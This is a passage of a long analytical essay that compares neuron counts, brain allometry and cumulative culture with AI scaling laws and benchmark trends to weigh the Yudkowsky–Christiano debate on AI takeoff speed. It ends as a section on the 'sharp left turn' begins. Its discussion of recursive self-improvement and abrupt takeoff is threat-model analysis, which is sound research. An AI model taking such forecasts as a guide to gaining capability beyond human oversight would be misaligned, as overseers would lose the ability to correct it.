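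Whales looked like a worse problem for the theory. Alexander cites an estimate of 37 billion neurons in the neocortex of a pilot whale, more than twice the human number. The estimate came from stereology, which extrapolates from samples of sliced tissue. The same technique gave 12.8 billion for the minke whale, but *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* reports only 3.2 billion using the isotropic fractionator. If the pilot whale estimate is too high by the same factor, the true number is about 9 billion. That would fit the theory, but it is a guess until someone recounts a pilot whale's neurons.

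Birds provide the best evidence against using brain mass as a measure of intelligence. Flight favours light heads, and birds evolved small, tightly packed neurons. *Bird brains* describes a study by Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues, who found that songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same size. A larger share of the birds' neurons is also in the forebrain, which includes the pallium, the counterpart of our cortex. This helps explain how such small brains can support tool use. Bird species that innovate more also tend to have more neurons in the pallium, according to *Recent developments in parrot cognition*.

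Yet ravens' abilities are also hard to explain by neuron count. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* compared ravens with apes on tests designed for primates and found similar performance in most areas. A raven has about 1.2 billion neurons in its pallium, while a chimpanzee has five or six times as many in its cortex. Either the tests don't measure what the apes' extra neurons do, or something else, such as the shorter distances between a bird's neurons, makes up for the difference.

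### A ladder from insects to humans

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used brain sizes to estimate what more computing power might buy. In a 2018 podcast interview he listed insects, small fish, lizards, rats, crows, primates and humans, and said that each step was roughly a tenfold increase. Some of the counts behind such a ladder are:

| Animal | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cortex or pallium |
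|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 1 million | – |
| Rat | 200 million | 31 million |
| Raven | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | 6–7 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

Alexander similarly wrote that if AIs ever work the way animal brains do, we should expect their abilities to scale "linearly-ish" with computing power, which he thought was growing tenfold every 5 to 12 years. He added that giraffes have a tenth as many neurons as humans, so an AI could go from a giraffe's abilities to a human's in about a decade.

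Christiano's ladder has become more relevant as forecasts of AI progress have become more extreme. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* considers a company whose AIs have fully automated its research. Its median guess for the first year is progress equivalent to about six tenfold increases in computation. On the ladder, insects and humans are six steps apart.

There is a plausible reason why more neurons would help. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?*, Alexander suggests that brains and neural networks have more concepts to represent than neurons, so each neuron has to help represent several, which can interfere with each other. A larger network has less of this interference. It can also represent more possible solutions, which makes it easier to find one that works.

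But nobody knows how to measure the height of the steps. "Linearly-ish" suggests that ten times the computation makes a system ten times as capable, whereas Christiano claims only that it moves the system up one step. Without a unit of animal intelligence, we can't tell which is right. For *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019), AI Impacts gave 83 participants anonymous descriptions of two birds and two primates. In each pair, one animal had about twice as many neurons as the other. On balance, participants judged the animals with more neurons to be more intelligent, mainly because those animals used tools a lot. The study compared only one pair of steps, and much of its result depends on tool use. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* rejects the idea of ranking species as uniformly more or less intelligent.

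Comparing animals with machines is even harder. Cotra noted that DeepMind's StarCraft program used about as much computation while playing as a honeybee's brain does, and seemed about as impressive. Alexander questioned what ability the program and the bee shared that could be compared.

It is also unclear what in a model corresponds to a neuron. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, about twice the number of neurons in a human brain. But a weight is the strength of a connection, and the brain has at least 100 trillion connections, hundreds of times more than GPT-3. Comparing weights to connections instead of neurons therefore shrinks GPT-3 relative to the brain by a factor of roughly 1,000 or more. Biological neurons may also do more computation than artificial ones. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London found in 2021 that it took an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate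 a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron.

Developers usually increase the amount of data along with the number of weights, so a model ten times larger needs about a hundred times the training computation. At the recent growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, computation takes about 3.6 years to grow a hundredfold, compared with 1.8 years to grow tenfold.

### Sutskever's graph

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2024 to start the company Safe Superintelligence, brought allometry into the debate about scaling in a December 2024 talk at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲* contains a transcript. He said that pretraining as people knew it would end because computing power keeps growing while "we have but one internet". He then showed a graph of brain mass against body mass on logarithmic axes. Most mammals lay along one line, and non-human primates followed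 much the same pattern. Hominids, meaning humans and extinct relatives such as *Homo habilis* and the Neanderthals, lay along a steeper line.

Sutskever saw this as a precedent from biology for a different kind of scaling. In his view, AI researchers had so far scaled only the first thing they had learned how to scale, and he was confident they would find other things to scale. *An observation on self play* also interprets the slide as a claim that there are several scaling laws, of which AI researchers have found one.

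The hominid line is steeper than the others, but it compares different things. The mammals on the graph are mostly living species of different sizes, while the hominids are largely a sequence of relatives over time. Early members of the human lineage weighed perhaps 40 kg and had brains of about 450 g. Modern humans have about 3 times the brain mass and 1.6 times the body mass, which gives a slope of roughly 2.3. If this slope were a general law, a 150 kg human would have a 9 kg brain. The line is steep because brains grew much more than bodies did, which doesn't imply a new way of building brains. Herculano-Houzel's counts suggest that hominid brains kept the usual primate relationship between brain mass and number of neurons.

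Neither axis of the graph measures ability, and language models have nothing like body mass. The graph therefore can't show that it is possible to get more ability from the same amount of computation, or how to do so. It is a reasonable reminder that an established trend can change, though there are many closer examples in the history of technology.

Sutskever made a stronger case, without relying on the graph, in *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He divided recent AI history into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025. He did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, mainly because models generalise "dramatically worse than people". A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Evolution may have prepared us for that by giving us good vision, but it can't have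 prepared us specifically for mathematics or programming, which are too recent. Sutskever concluded that people must have some better general way of learning, which proves that one is possible. He allowed that there might be an obstacle if human neurons compute more than we think.

His company is betting on new ideas rather than maximum scale, so he has a stake in this conclusion. He also expected existing methods to "go some distance and then peter out". They had not petered out by late 2026, when AI systems were proving famous open conjectures. But those systems benefited from reinforcement learning and long reasoning as well as size, and they still needed far more data than a person, so his point about generalisation stands.

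### What a scaling law says

Neural scaling laws are more precise than anything in the neuron-count debate. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss on new text, N the number of weights, and D the number of word fragments in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because text is never fully predictable. The original estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. A later reanalysis found somewhat different constants but the same general shape.

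Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and learned from 1.4 trillion fragments. For these numbers the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Making both N and D ten times larger takes a hundred times as much computation and lowers the loss to about 1.81. The model's typical probability for the correct next fragment rises from about 14% to 16%. Sutskever worries that data can't keep growing because there is only one internet. If only the model grows, the data term doesn't change, so the loss can never fall below about 1.85.

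Scaling laws and brain allometry are both power laws, but allometry relates one size to another, while a scaling law relates size to performance. Biologists have no equivalent of L for animals. The formula also includes experience, which the neuron ladder leaves out. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a model should train on about 20 fragments per weight to use its computation best. If each of the brain's 100 trillion connections counts as a weight, a person would need about two quadrillion words, and nobody hears even a billion by adulthood. Brains evidently don't follow the same rule. Images, sounds and touch would add a lot of data, but people blind or deaf from birth still learn language from much less data than a model needs.

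### Do abilities appear suddenly?

The loss falls smoothly, but performance on the tasks users care about may not improve as smoothly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. They called an ability emergent if it was absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then improved sharply.

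Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps often come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose an answer has ten parts and earns credit only if all of them are right. If the model gets each part right with probability p, and errors are independent, it scores p¹⁰ on average. As p rises steadily from 50% to 80%, 90% and 99%, the score rises from 0.1% to 11%, 35% and 90%.

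They tested this by giving GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct sums, which turned the sudden jump into a gradual improvement. With more test questions, even the smaller models scored above zero. In BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods. They also made ordinary image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough measure.

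This explains many of the jumps but probably not all of them. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even with smooth measures. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained many small models that differed only in their random starting weights. On some tasks the models fell into two groups, those that had found a general solution and those that hadn't. The probability of finding one rose gradually with model size. Someone who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump at a size determined partly by luck.

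A falling pretraining loss is good evidence that a model is improving, but it is often a poor predictor of what the model will be able to do. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reported in 2025 that performance on particular tasks followed a simple trend with pretraining loss in only 39% of the cases they examined.

The run of solved mathematical problems in 2026 shows why all-or-nothing scores still matter, since a proof with one serious gap isn't a proof. If an argument has 200 steps and a system gets each right 99% of the time, it completes the whole argument 13% of the time. At 99.9%, it succeeds 82% of the time. A modest improvement in reliability can therefore turn a system that rarely solves open problems into one that often does. Even if a jump in scores comes from all-or-nothing scoring, it can have sudden practical effects where people need the whole answer to be right.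 This calculation is only an illustration, because real systems also check and correct their work, and the 2026 results don't isolate the effect of model size.

### Thresholds in brains

The same argument applies to human evolution. "Has language" and "has built a civilisation" are all-or-nothing measures, and no living primate has a neuron count between those of the other great apes (roughly 30 billion) and humans (86 billion). We therefore can't tell whether cognitive ability jumped at a threshold or improved steeply but steadily as neuron counts grew.

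Fossils don't show a threshold in brain size. Brain volume in the human lineage rose from about 450 to 1,350 cubic centimetres over about three million years, with many intermediate species. *Homo floresiensis*, a small human relative from Indonesia, apparently made stone tools with a brain of only about 420 cubic centimetres. Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours. Among living people, brain volume explains only about 6% of the variation in intelligence test scores, according to a 2015 analysis by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues.

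A threshold could still exist in something that fossils don't preserve, such as the ability to learn grammar. Such a threshold would be some evidence that learning systems can change abruptly as they grow, but it wouldn't indicate which abilities will change in AI models or at what size. Researchers can study that directly by training models of many sizes, repeating the runs many times, and scoring the models on both smooth and all-or-nothing measures.

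The timing of human achievements is also a problem for explanations based on size. Our species had brains of roughly their present size 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago, and writing came later. Brain growth may have made both possible, but something else, most likely the accumulation of culture, determined when they happened.

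## The gap between chimpanzees and humans as a forecast of sudden gains

The human and chimpanzee lineages separated 6 to 7 million years ago. At most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees now live in the wild, all in Africa, while over eight billion people live almost everywhere on land. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued since 2008 that this contrast is evidence about AI. In his view, evolution had little time to change the brain after the split, so a fairly small change must have led to an enormous gain in power, and a fairly small improvement to an AI might do the same. If so, takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, could be very abrupt.

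### The argument from human evolution

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the subject in late 2008. Hanson expected AI to speed up the whole economy, with improvements spreading among many competitors, while Yudkowsky thought a single AI might improve itself and leave everyone else behind.

Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008) is a dialogue between two observers who know the history of life but have never seen an intelligence. Believer predicts that apes with language will design complex machines within centuries. Skeptic answers that brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without producing such machines, and that chimpanzees, which share 95% of these apes' genome, should be 95% as good at trading ideas. Believer suggests there may be "discontinuous returns on brain complexity" and offers several possible reasons. Learning in childhood might compound like interest,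 slightly better abstraction might make the search for ideas much faster, or one missing component might account for the difference.

When a commenter called this a surface analogy, Yudkowsky agreed and added that the debate would have ended if the analogy proved anything. The dialogue shows that relying on precedent would have failed badly at least once, but not how often this happens. Another commenter pointed out that chimpanzees couldn't acquire the genes behind the human advantage because species rarely exchange genes. People copy one another's inventions, so an AI developer would need some comparable barrier to stay far ahead.

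Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, made a more careful case, centered on how much a system gains when it uses its intelligence to become more intelligent. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, where each neutron led on average to k new ones. If k is below 1, the chain dies out after 1/(1 − k) neutrons, which is 10 for k = 0.9 and 100 for k = 0.99. If k is above 1, the number grows until something stops it. The physicists in Chicago raised k gradually, and on 2 December 1942 it reached 1.0006. The reaction then doubled every two minutes until they shut it down. A small, steady change in a cause can therefore have an abrupt effect if it pushes a feedback loop past a threshold. Yudkowsky did not offer the reactor as evidence that AI has such a loop.

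For that he turned partly to the energy our brains use, about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation let the brain do the same thinking with 19%. If extra thinking had brought little benefit, or extra neurons had added little thinking, selection would have favoured a smaller brain that did the same work with less energy. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so extra neurons must have added enough thinking, and that thinking enough benefit, to justify the energy they used. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox. More efficient lamps, for example, can lead people to spend more on lighting in total because light has become better value.

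Yudkowsky concluded that intelligence can increase a great deal without an exponential increase in hardware, since by his figures the brain grew only about fourfold while its wiring improved. This is a reasonable inference, but it concerns benefits measured in surviving offspring. Larger brains may have helped people leave more offspring because there was more and more knowledge to learn from others, in which case the benefit depended on culture as well as neurons. The brain also grew gradually, over about three million years, while human capabilities rose abruptly much later.

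### Christiano's answer

Paul Christiano replied in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* that chimpanzees were not under selection for science, technology or the accumulation of culture, so we shouldn't be surprised if fairly simple changes would have made them much better at all three. Evolution can't favour a skill for its benefits to distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain far less from passing on knowledge than their group does. When conditions changed and individuals began to benefit from these skills, the skills could improve quickly.

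If a farmer breeds dogs only for herding, one litter may happen to be excellent at finding truffles, and the dogs' truffle-finding ability would jump. A breeder who selected for truffle-finding from the start would see gradual progress. Christiano thinks AI developers resemble the second breeder because they aim for usefulness throughout, so "progress in usefulness is much more likely to be linear".

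Christiano's gradual takeoff would still be extremely fast by ordinary standards. He defined it as world output doubling over four years before it first doubles within a single year. At the recent growth rate of about 3% a year, output takes 23 years to double, whereas doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year. Scott Alexander reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

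When the two men discussed the essay in 2021, Yudkowsky objected that it explains only the timing of human success. He thought it more important that a limited number of genetic changes, made to an ape whose other genes had evolved for an ape's life, produced an animal that could eventually build nuclear power stations. He concluded that some small changes to a mind must produce a very wide range of abilities, and that AI researchers might find one regardless of what evolution was selecting for.

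This is a good argument that such a change is possible. Christiano's forecast, however, depends on what developers will have built before a system becomes general. If they already have systems that are nearly as useful, the newly general system will add less than humans added to a world of apes. Human evolution can't show whether developers will have such systems, because nobody was selecting apes for usefulness.

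### Why other animals have so little culture

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, examined Christiano's answer in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). Ngo thinks chimpanzees have good general and social abilities but lack the cultural ones: language, imitation and teaching. Parrots can pronounce words, yet no other animal has even a simple version of human language. Ngo considered three explanations and estimated how likely each was to be the most important:

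| Why other animals lack advanced cultural skills | Ngo's estimate | What this would suggest about AI |
|---|---|---|
| The skills are of little use to animals with weaker general and social abilities | 40% | An ability may suddenly become valuable once others are good enough |
| The skills would be useful, but selection did not directly favour them | 45% | Developers who aim for usefulness may make steadier progress |
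| The skills are too complex to evolve without stronger general and social abilities | 15% | Some abilities may improve quickly once their prerequisites exist |

Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland's work on the accuracy of copying is evidence that culture becomes useful abruptly. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, a chain of learners has an expected length of 1/(1 − p), the same formula as for the reactor. Raising p from 90% to 95% doubles the expected length from 10 to 20, and raising it to 99% increases the length to 100. A modest improvement in memory or attention could therefore make skills last much longer, leaving more time for somebody to improve them. But the calculation assumes that all skills are equally easy to copy. If some are harder than others, the number of lasting skills may rise gradually as copying improves.

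Christiano's explanation, that selection didn't favour culture directly, is plausible. Language is useless to a lone speaker, listeners risk being deceived, and someone who shares valuable knowledge may get nothing in return. But many animals have evolved other kinds of cooperation despite similar problems, often starting among relatives. If early forms of culture would have been even more useful to chimpanzees than these other kinds of cooperation, it is odd that culture did not evolve in the same way. Ngo still gave this explanation the highest probability, because he could imagine people breeding chimpanzees for cultural skills and succeeding within a few thousand years.

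Ngo also doubted that AI developers would reliably do better than evolution. Many researchers dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969, and other sciences have overlooked equally important ideas. The longer an idea goes unnoticed, the more computing power may be available when somebody tries it. If the idea adds a fixed amount of ability, the delay doesn't change the size of the gain. But if it triples the value of the available computation, it adds the equivalent of 20 units of computation when developers have 10, and 2,000 when they have 1,000.

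Developers may also be unable to train for what they want. They can easily reward correct answers to test questions, but not good judgement over several years. They might instead train on whatever they can measure and hope that general ability follows, as happened with GPT-3. Their intention to build useful systems would then do little to prevent jumps in ability.

As Ngo reads it, Christiano's answer depends on two claims. Ngo gave a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI. If the claims were independent, the chance that both are true would be 15%, but Ngo called his estimates very rough and moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff.

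Ngo's standard for developers seems too strict. Usefulness can rise fairly smoothly even if developers miss some good ideas, as long as they keep choosing more useful systems over less useful ones, which evolution was not doing at all. Ngo himself mentions another reason to expect smooth progress: people can do the parts of a job that an AI does badly. A program that writes good code but bad documentation is still worth paying for, whereas a wild animal that is bad at one essential task usually dies.

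### Children, apes and monkeys

Both sides would benefit from knowing what changed in our ancestors. According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, humans start out with special skills for learning from other people, and most of our other advantages come from what we learn through them. The main alternative, the general intelligence hypothesis, is that larger brains make humans better at every kind of thinking.

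In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children. The children were two and a half years old, so they had been talking for about a year but had not been to school. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a reward as it moved, judging which of two quantities was larger, or reaching for something with a stick. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze, working out what a person was trying to do, or solving a problem after a demonstration.

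On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees each responded correctly about 68% of the time, and orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, children scored about 74% and the apes between 33% and 36%. The children beat the chimpanzees at some physical tasks, including three about cause and effect, but the chimpanzees were better at combining quantities and using a stick. If humans differed only in having more general ability, the children should have led by a similar margin in both areas.

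The social result is striking, though the apes may have been at some disadvantage because they had to interpret a member of another species. The physical result is harder to interpret. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tasks to 18 macaques and baboons, which have much smaller brains than chimpanzees, and found that their results were largely comparable to those of the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports similar results for ravens. Either these animals are about equally good at physical reasoning, or the tasks are too easy or too crude to reveal the differences. If the tasks can't distinguish a baboon from a chimpanzee, we can't conclude much from their failure to distinguish a chimpanzee from a child. Human brains also keep developing long after the age of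 two and a half.

Learning from others may have improved individual intelligence as well. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. All the animals lived in zoos under similar conditions, and the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. Forss and colleagues think that more chances to learn from others led to stronger selection for learning in general. The study compares only two species, which differ in other ways too, but it is a reason not to treat culture and individual intelligence as rival explanations, since each may have increased the value of the other.

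### Knowledge that outlives its inventors

Culture is cumulative when people improve what they inherit and pass the improvements on. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich collected the best-known evidence for its importance in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), including cases of explorers who had normal human brains but lacked local knowledge. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers learned to eat nardoo, a fern, but apparently not how to prepare it safely. Raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. Burke and Wills died, but their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

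Henrich also helped run an experiment, led by Michael Muthukrishna, in which people learned to use unfamiliar image-editing software. Over ten "generations", each new participant received help from earlier ones. Skill rose over the generations when newcomers could learn from five predecessors, but not when they had only one.

In 2004 Henrich proposed a simple model of why numbers matter. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse than that person, by an average that depends on α, but luck and insight vary by an amount β, so a few do better. In a population of N learners, average skill changes in each generation by

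−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

If α is seven times β, skill grows only when there are more than about 616 learners. With 300 learners, it falls by 0.7β per generation, and with 3,000 it rises by 1.6β. So a growing population can go from losing skills to accumulating them without any change in its members' brains. Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians apparently lost bone tools and other technologies after rising seas cut them off from Australia. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence doesn't support a general link between population size and cultural complexity. This makes the Tasmanian case doubtful, but there is much broader support for the basic point that accumulation depends on how people learn from one another as well as on how clever they are.

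Given this evidence, the gap between chimpanzees and humans is a poor guide to what a small improvement in a single brain, or a single AI, would achieve alone. A human raised without any culture would be far less capable than the people Yudkowsky compares with chimpanzees. Most of the difference in power arose over the last 12,000 years, while people's brains stayed about the same size.

### Can chimpanzees accumulate culture?

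Biologists have long regarded cumulative culture as uniquely human. Some argue that apes never copy know-how. On this view, a chimpanzee that sees others feeding at a termite mound learns that the mound has food and then works out the technique alone, so its group can never go beyond what a single chimpanzee could invent.

van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested this on 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. They built a box that released peanuts if a chimpanzee fetched a wooden ball, pulled out a drawer, held it open, put the ball into a hole in it and pushed it shut. The chimpanzees had the box and about 75 balls for three months, and none of them solved it. The researchers then trained one female in each of the two groups. Over 39 two-hour sessions per group, 14 of the other 64 chimpanzees learned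 the skill, and each of them had watched a successful attempt at least nine times beforehand. The order in which they learned also fitted who had watched whom.

Thieves at the university stole recordings of hundreds of attempts from the first three months, so the evidence that the chimpanzees tried hard before the demonstrations rests partly on what the researchers remember. Even so, the result makes it hard to claim that chimpanzees can learn only what they could have invented. The study also shows how unreliable their copying is, since one chimpanzee watched 406 successful attempts and never solved the box.

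Chimpanzee traditions may change so slowly partly because chimpanzees are reluctant to abandon a method that works. *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes* (2016) describes an experiment in which chimpanzees learned a laborious way to get a food token out of a puzzle box and then saw another chimpanzee use a better one. Few of them switched while the old method still worked. When the old method became much less efficient, most of those that saw the demonstration did switch, and most of these later combined parts of what they had learned.

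Christophe Boesch, who studied wild chimpanzees for over 30 years, argued that they already have some cumulative culture. According to *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees*, his examples include local techniques for cracking nuts and for getting honey or termites from underground that seem to build on more widespread methods. Nobody watched these techniques develop, so their history is an inference. Accumulation may not even require copying know-how. Van Leeuwen and colleagues cite an experiment in which homing pigeons, without copying know-how, found more efficient routes over several "generations" as inexperienced birds replaced experienced ones.

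These findings suggest that the difference between chimpanzees and humans may have begun as one of degree. If chimpanzees copy less accurately and rarely adopt improvements, their skills will stagnate or disappear, while somewhat better learners could keep building on theirs. This supports Yudkowsky's view that small differences can have enormous consequences, although in this case the consequences came through culture, over tens of thousands of years.

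### A change that can happen only once

Magnus Vinding's *Chimps, Humans, and AI* uses the cultural explanation to argue that nothing similar will happen again. Humans went from having no symbolic language to having one, and from no cumulative technology to an enormous amount. Vinding calls these "zero-to-one" differences. A future AI could improve our physics, but it can't repeat the step from no physics to some. Vinding adds that both changes happened between early and modern humans, through exchanges among many people, so anyone who attributes them to better individual brains will expect too much from a single improved AI.

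Research suggests that chimpanzees may have a little culture, but the difference between them and humans is large enough that this doesn't defeat Vinding's argument. A more serious problem is that he assumes the remaining steps are smaller. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection in 2013. He accepted that our ancestors had crossed important thresholds, but doubted that such a young species had already crossed all of them. People still can't copy a skill directly from one brain to another, duplicate an expert or rewrite their own brains. He also noted that the printing press apparently brought larger gains than writing or speech had, which would be surprising if the ability to accumulate knowledge had already delivered nearly all its benefits. But he conceded that going from no accumulation to a little could matter more than any later improvement.

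Vinding's other evidence comes from chess. Computers could beat human novices in the 1950s but took until 1997 to beat the world champion, by which time they had about a million times more computing power. The best human rating so far is 2882, and Vinding cites estimates that perfect play would rate around 3600. With that gap, the best human would score about 1.6% against a perfect player, but is still closer in rating to a perfect player than to a beginner. If other abilities are similar, AI should take a long time to pass through the human range and won't get very far beyond it.

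Chess is unusual because perfect play can't beat a good enough defence, which limits how far ahead anyone can get. AI moved through the top of the human range much faster in mathematics, which has no such limit. In July 2025 it reached a gold-medal score in a contest for school students, and by late 2026 it was solving open problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. So the time AI takes to pass through the human range depends a great deal on the field and on how much effort developers put into it.

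Others have used the same facts about culture to argue for a fast takeoff. *Musings on Cumulative Cultural Evolution and AI* (2019), an essay on LessWrong, suggests that a species can build up considerable ability through individual learning before it starts to learn socially, and that social learning then releases this unused potential, making progress very rapid. AI systems might have similar unused potential.

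Language models fit this account poorly in one respect, because they have learned from human culture since the beginning of their training. Chimpanzees had no large body of accumulated knowledge to learn from, so a slightly better ability to learn from one would have gained them little. Even a weak language model has a huge amount of text to learn from, and each improvement in its ability to do so helps immediately. This favours Christiano's expectation of steady progress.

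Sudden gains may still be possible in how AI accumulates knowledge. A model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, so whatever it works out in one conversation is lost unless somebody saves it. If developers found a reliable way for models to keep and share what they learn, accumulation could speed up sharply, perhaps first within groups of AI agents. The size of that gain is unknown, and AI wouldn't start from zero as our ancestors did, because human culture already provides most of what models know.

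### Two measures of progress

If progress in AI resembled the gap between chimpanzees and humans, we might expect long periods in which systems were of little use, followed by a sudden change. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining the results of many benchmarks, is one way to look for such a pattern. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from the previous record of 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Five points is a little over four months of progress at the earlier rate, and the new score was above the trend. OpenAI's next model roughly tied it within days.

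The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring usefulness. It gives AI agents real freelance projects, in areas such as architecture, video animation and data analysis, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2's score is about sixteen times the best score from 13 months earlier and nearly double GPT-6 Astra's, though the two models are only five points apart on Epoch AI's index.

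The two measures can fit together without any sudden change in the models. Epoch AI's method assumes that a model's score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's overall capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a is how steeply scores rise as models improve. When C is far below D, improvements barely raise the score because nearly every task is still too hard. As C approaches D, the model becomes able to do many tasks at about the same time.

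We can apply this curve to the Remote Labor Index as an illustration. On a curve of this shape, each extra point of capability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. The odds are about 0.27 to 1 at 21% and 0.70 to 1 at 41.3%, so five points multiplied them by about 2.6, or by 1.21 per point. Starting from 2.5% and gaining a steady 14 points a year, the best agent would then make this progress:

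| Time since the start | Points gained | Projects completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 0 | 2.5% |
| 6 months | 7 | 9% |
| 12 months | 14 | 28% |
| 18 months | 21 | 61% |
| 24 months | 28 | 86% |

At 13 months the curve gives about 33%, compared with the actual 41.3%. An above-average year on Epoch AI's index could account for most of the difference. Only two models set the curve's steepness, and the 2025 agent used different surrounding software, so the agreement may be partly luck. Still, the estimate is enough to show that a sixteenfold rise in completed projects doesn't require a sixteenfold rise in ability. As with the all-or-nothing scores behind many emergent abilities, a project that is 90% right may count as a failure, so the last small improvements bring most of the visible success.

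So far, AI progress looks more like Christiano's picture than Yudkowsky's. AI systems became useful well before they could do everything people can, and better ones arrived in fairly small steps. However, the smooth index is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI chose its scale to compare models, and a one-point gain at 170 need not represent the same amount of progress as one at 130. On a different scale, the same progress could appear to accelerate. Measured by finished projects, which are what clients pay for, usefulness has risen very steeply. Christiano's claim that usefulness will improve smoothly is therefore hard to test without a specified measure of usefulness.

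### What is still untested

Both forecasts were mainly about a later stage of AI development than we have seen so far. Yudkowsky expected the sharpest change once an AI could greatly improve its own design, and in 2021 said that the economy might grow at its usual rate until then. Ordinary growth and steady gains on benchmarks today are compatible with his view. Christiano's definition of a gradual takeoff requires world output to double in four years, and nothing close to that has happened. Economic growth can also lag behind AI ability because of obstacles such as regulation or the time companies take to reorganise.

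AI now does a growing share of the work of improving AI, which is the feedback loop that Yudkowsky compared to a reactor. To know whether this loop is close to the threshold, we would need to measure how much further progress each improvement makes possible. The two indices can't show this because they record results without separating the contributions of AI, human researchers and additional computing power. Developers could estimate it by giving older models to some research teams and newer models to matched teams, then comparing how much each team improves the next system. Ngo's worry about overlooked ideas is even harder to test because we don't know which ideas have been overlooked.

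The curve for the Remote Labor Index predicts that a model with a score of 179 on Epoch AI's index will complete about 65% of the projects. This prediction could fail soon, since the earlier trend would reach that score around March 2027. A result near 65% would suggest that the same gradual process is continuing. If the model completed 95%, something more abrupt would probably have happened, and the comparison with our ancestors would deserve more weight.

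## Whether training corresponds to evolution, and the sharp left turn

Yudkowsky's argument from human evolution assumes that training an AI is like evolution. If training is more like raising a child, our evolutionary history is a much worse guide to how fast AI will improve. The choice of analogy matters most for the "sharp left turn", the hypothesis that an AI's abilities will at some point generalise much faster than training had been improving them.

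### Three mappings

Biology has two nested processes, evolution and lifetime learning. AI development has three: the researchers' search for designs and methods, the training run, and whatever the finished model works out in use. People have therefore matched the processes in different ways.

| Mapping | Counterpart of evolution | Counterpart of lifetime learning | Likely source of a sudden gain |
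|---|---|---|---|
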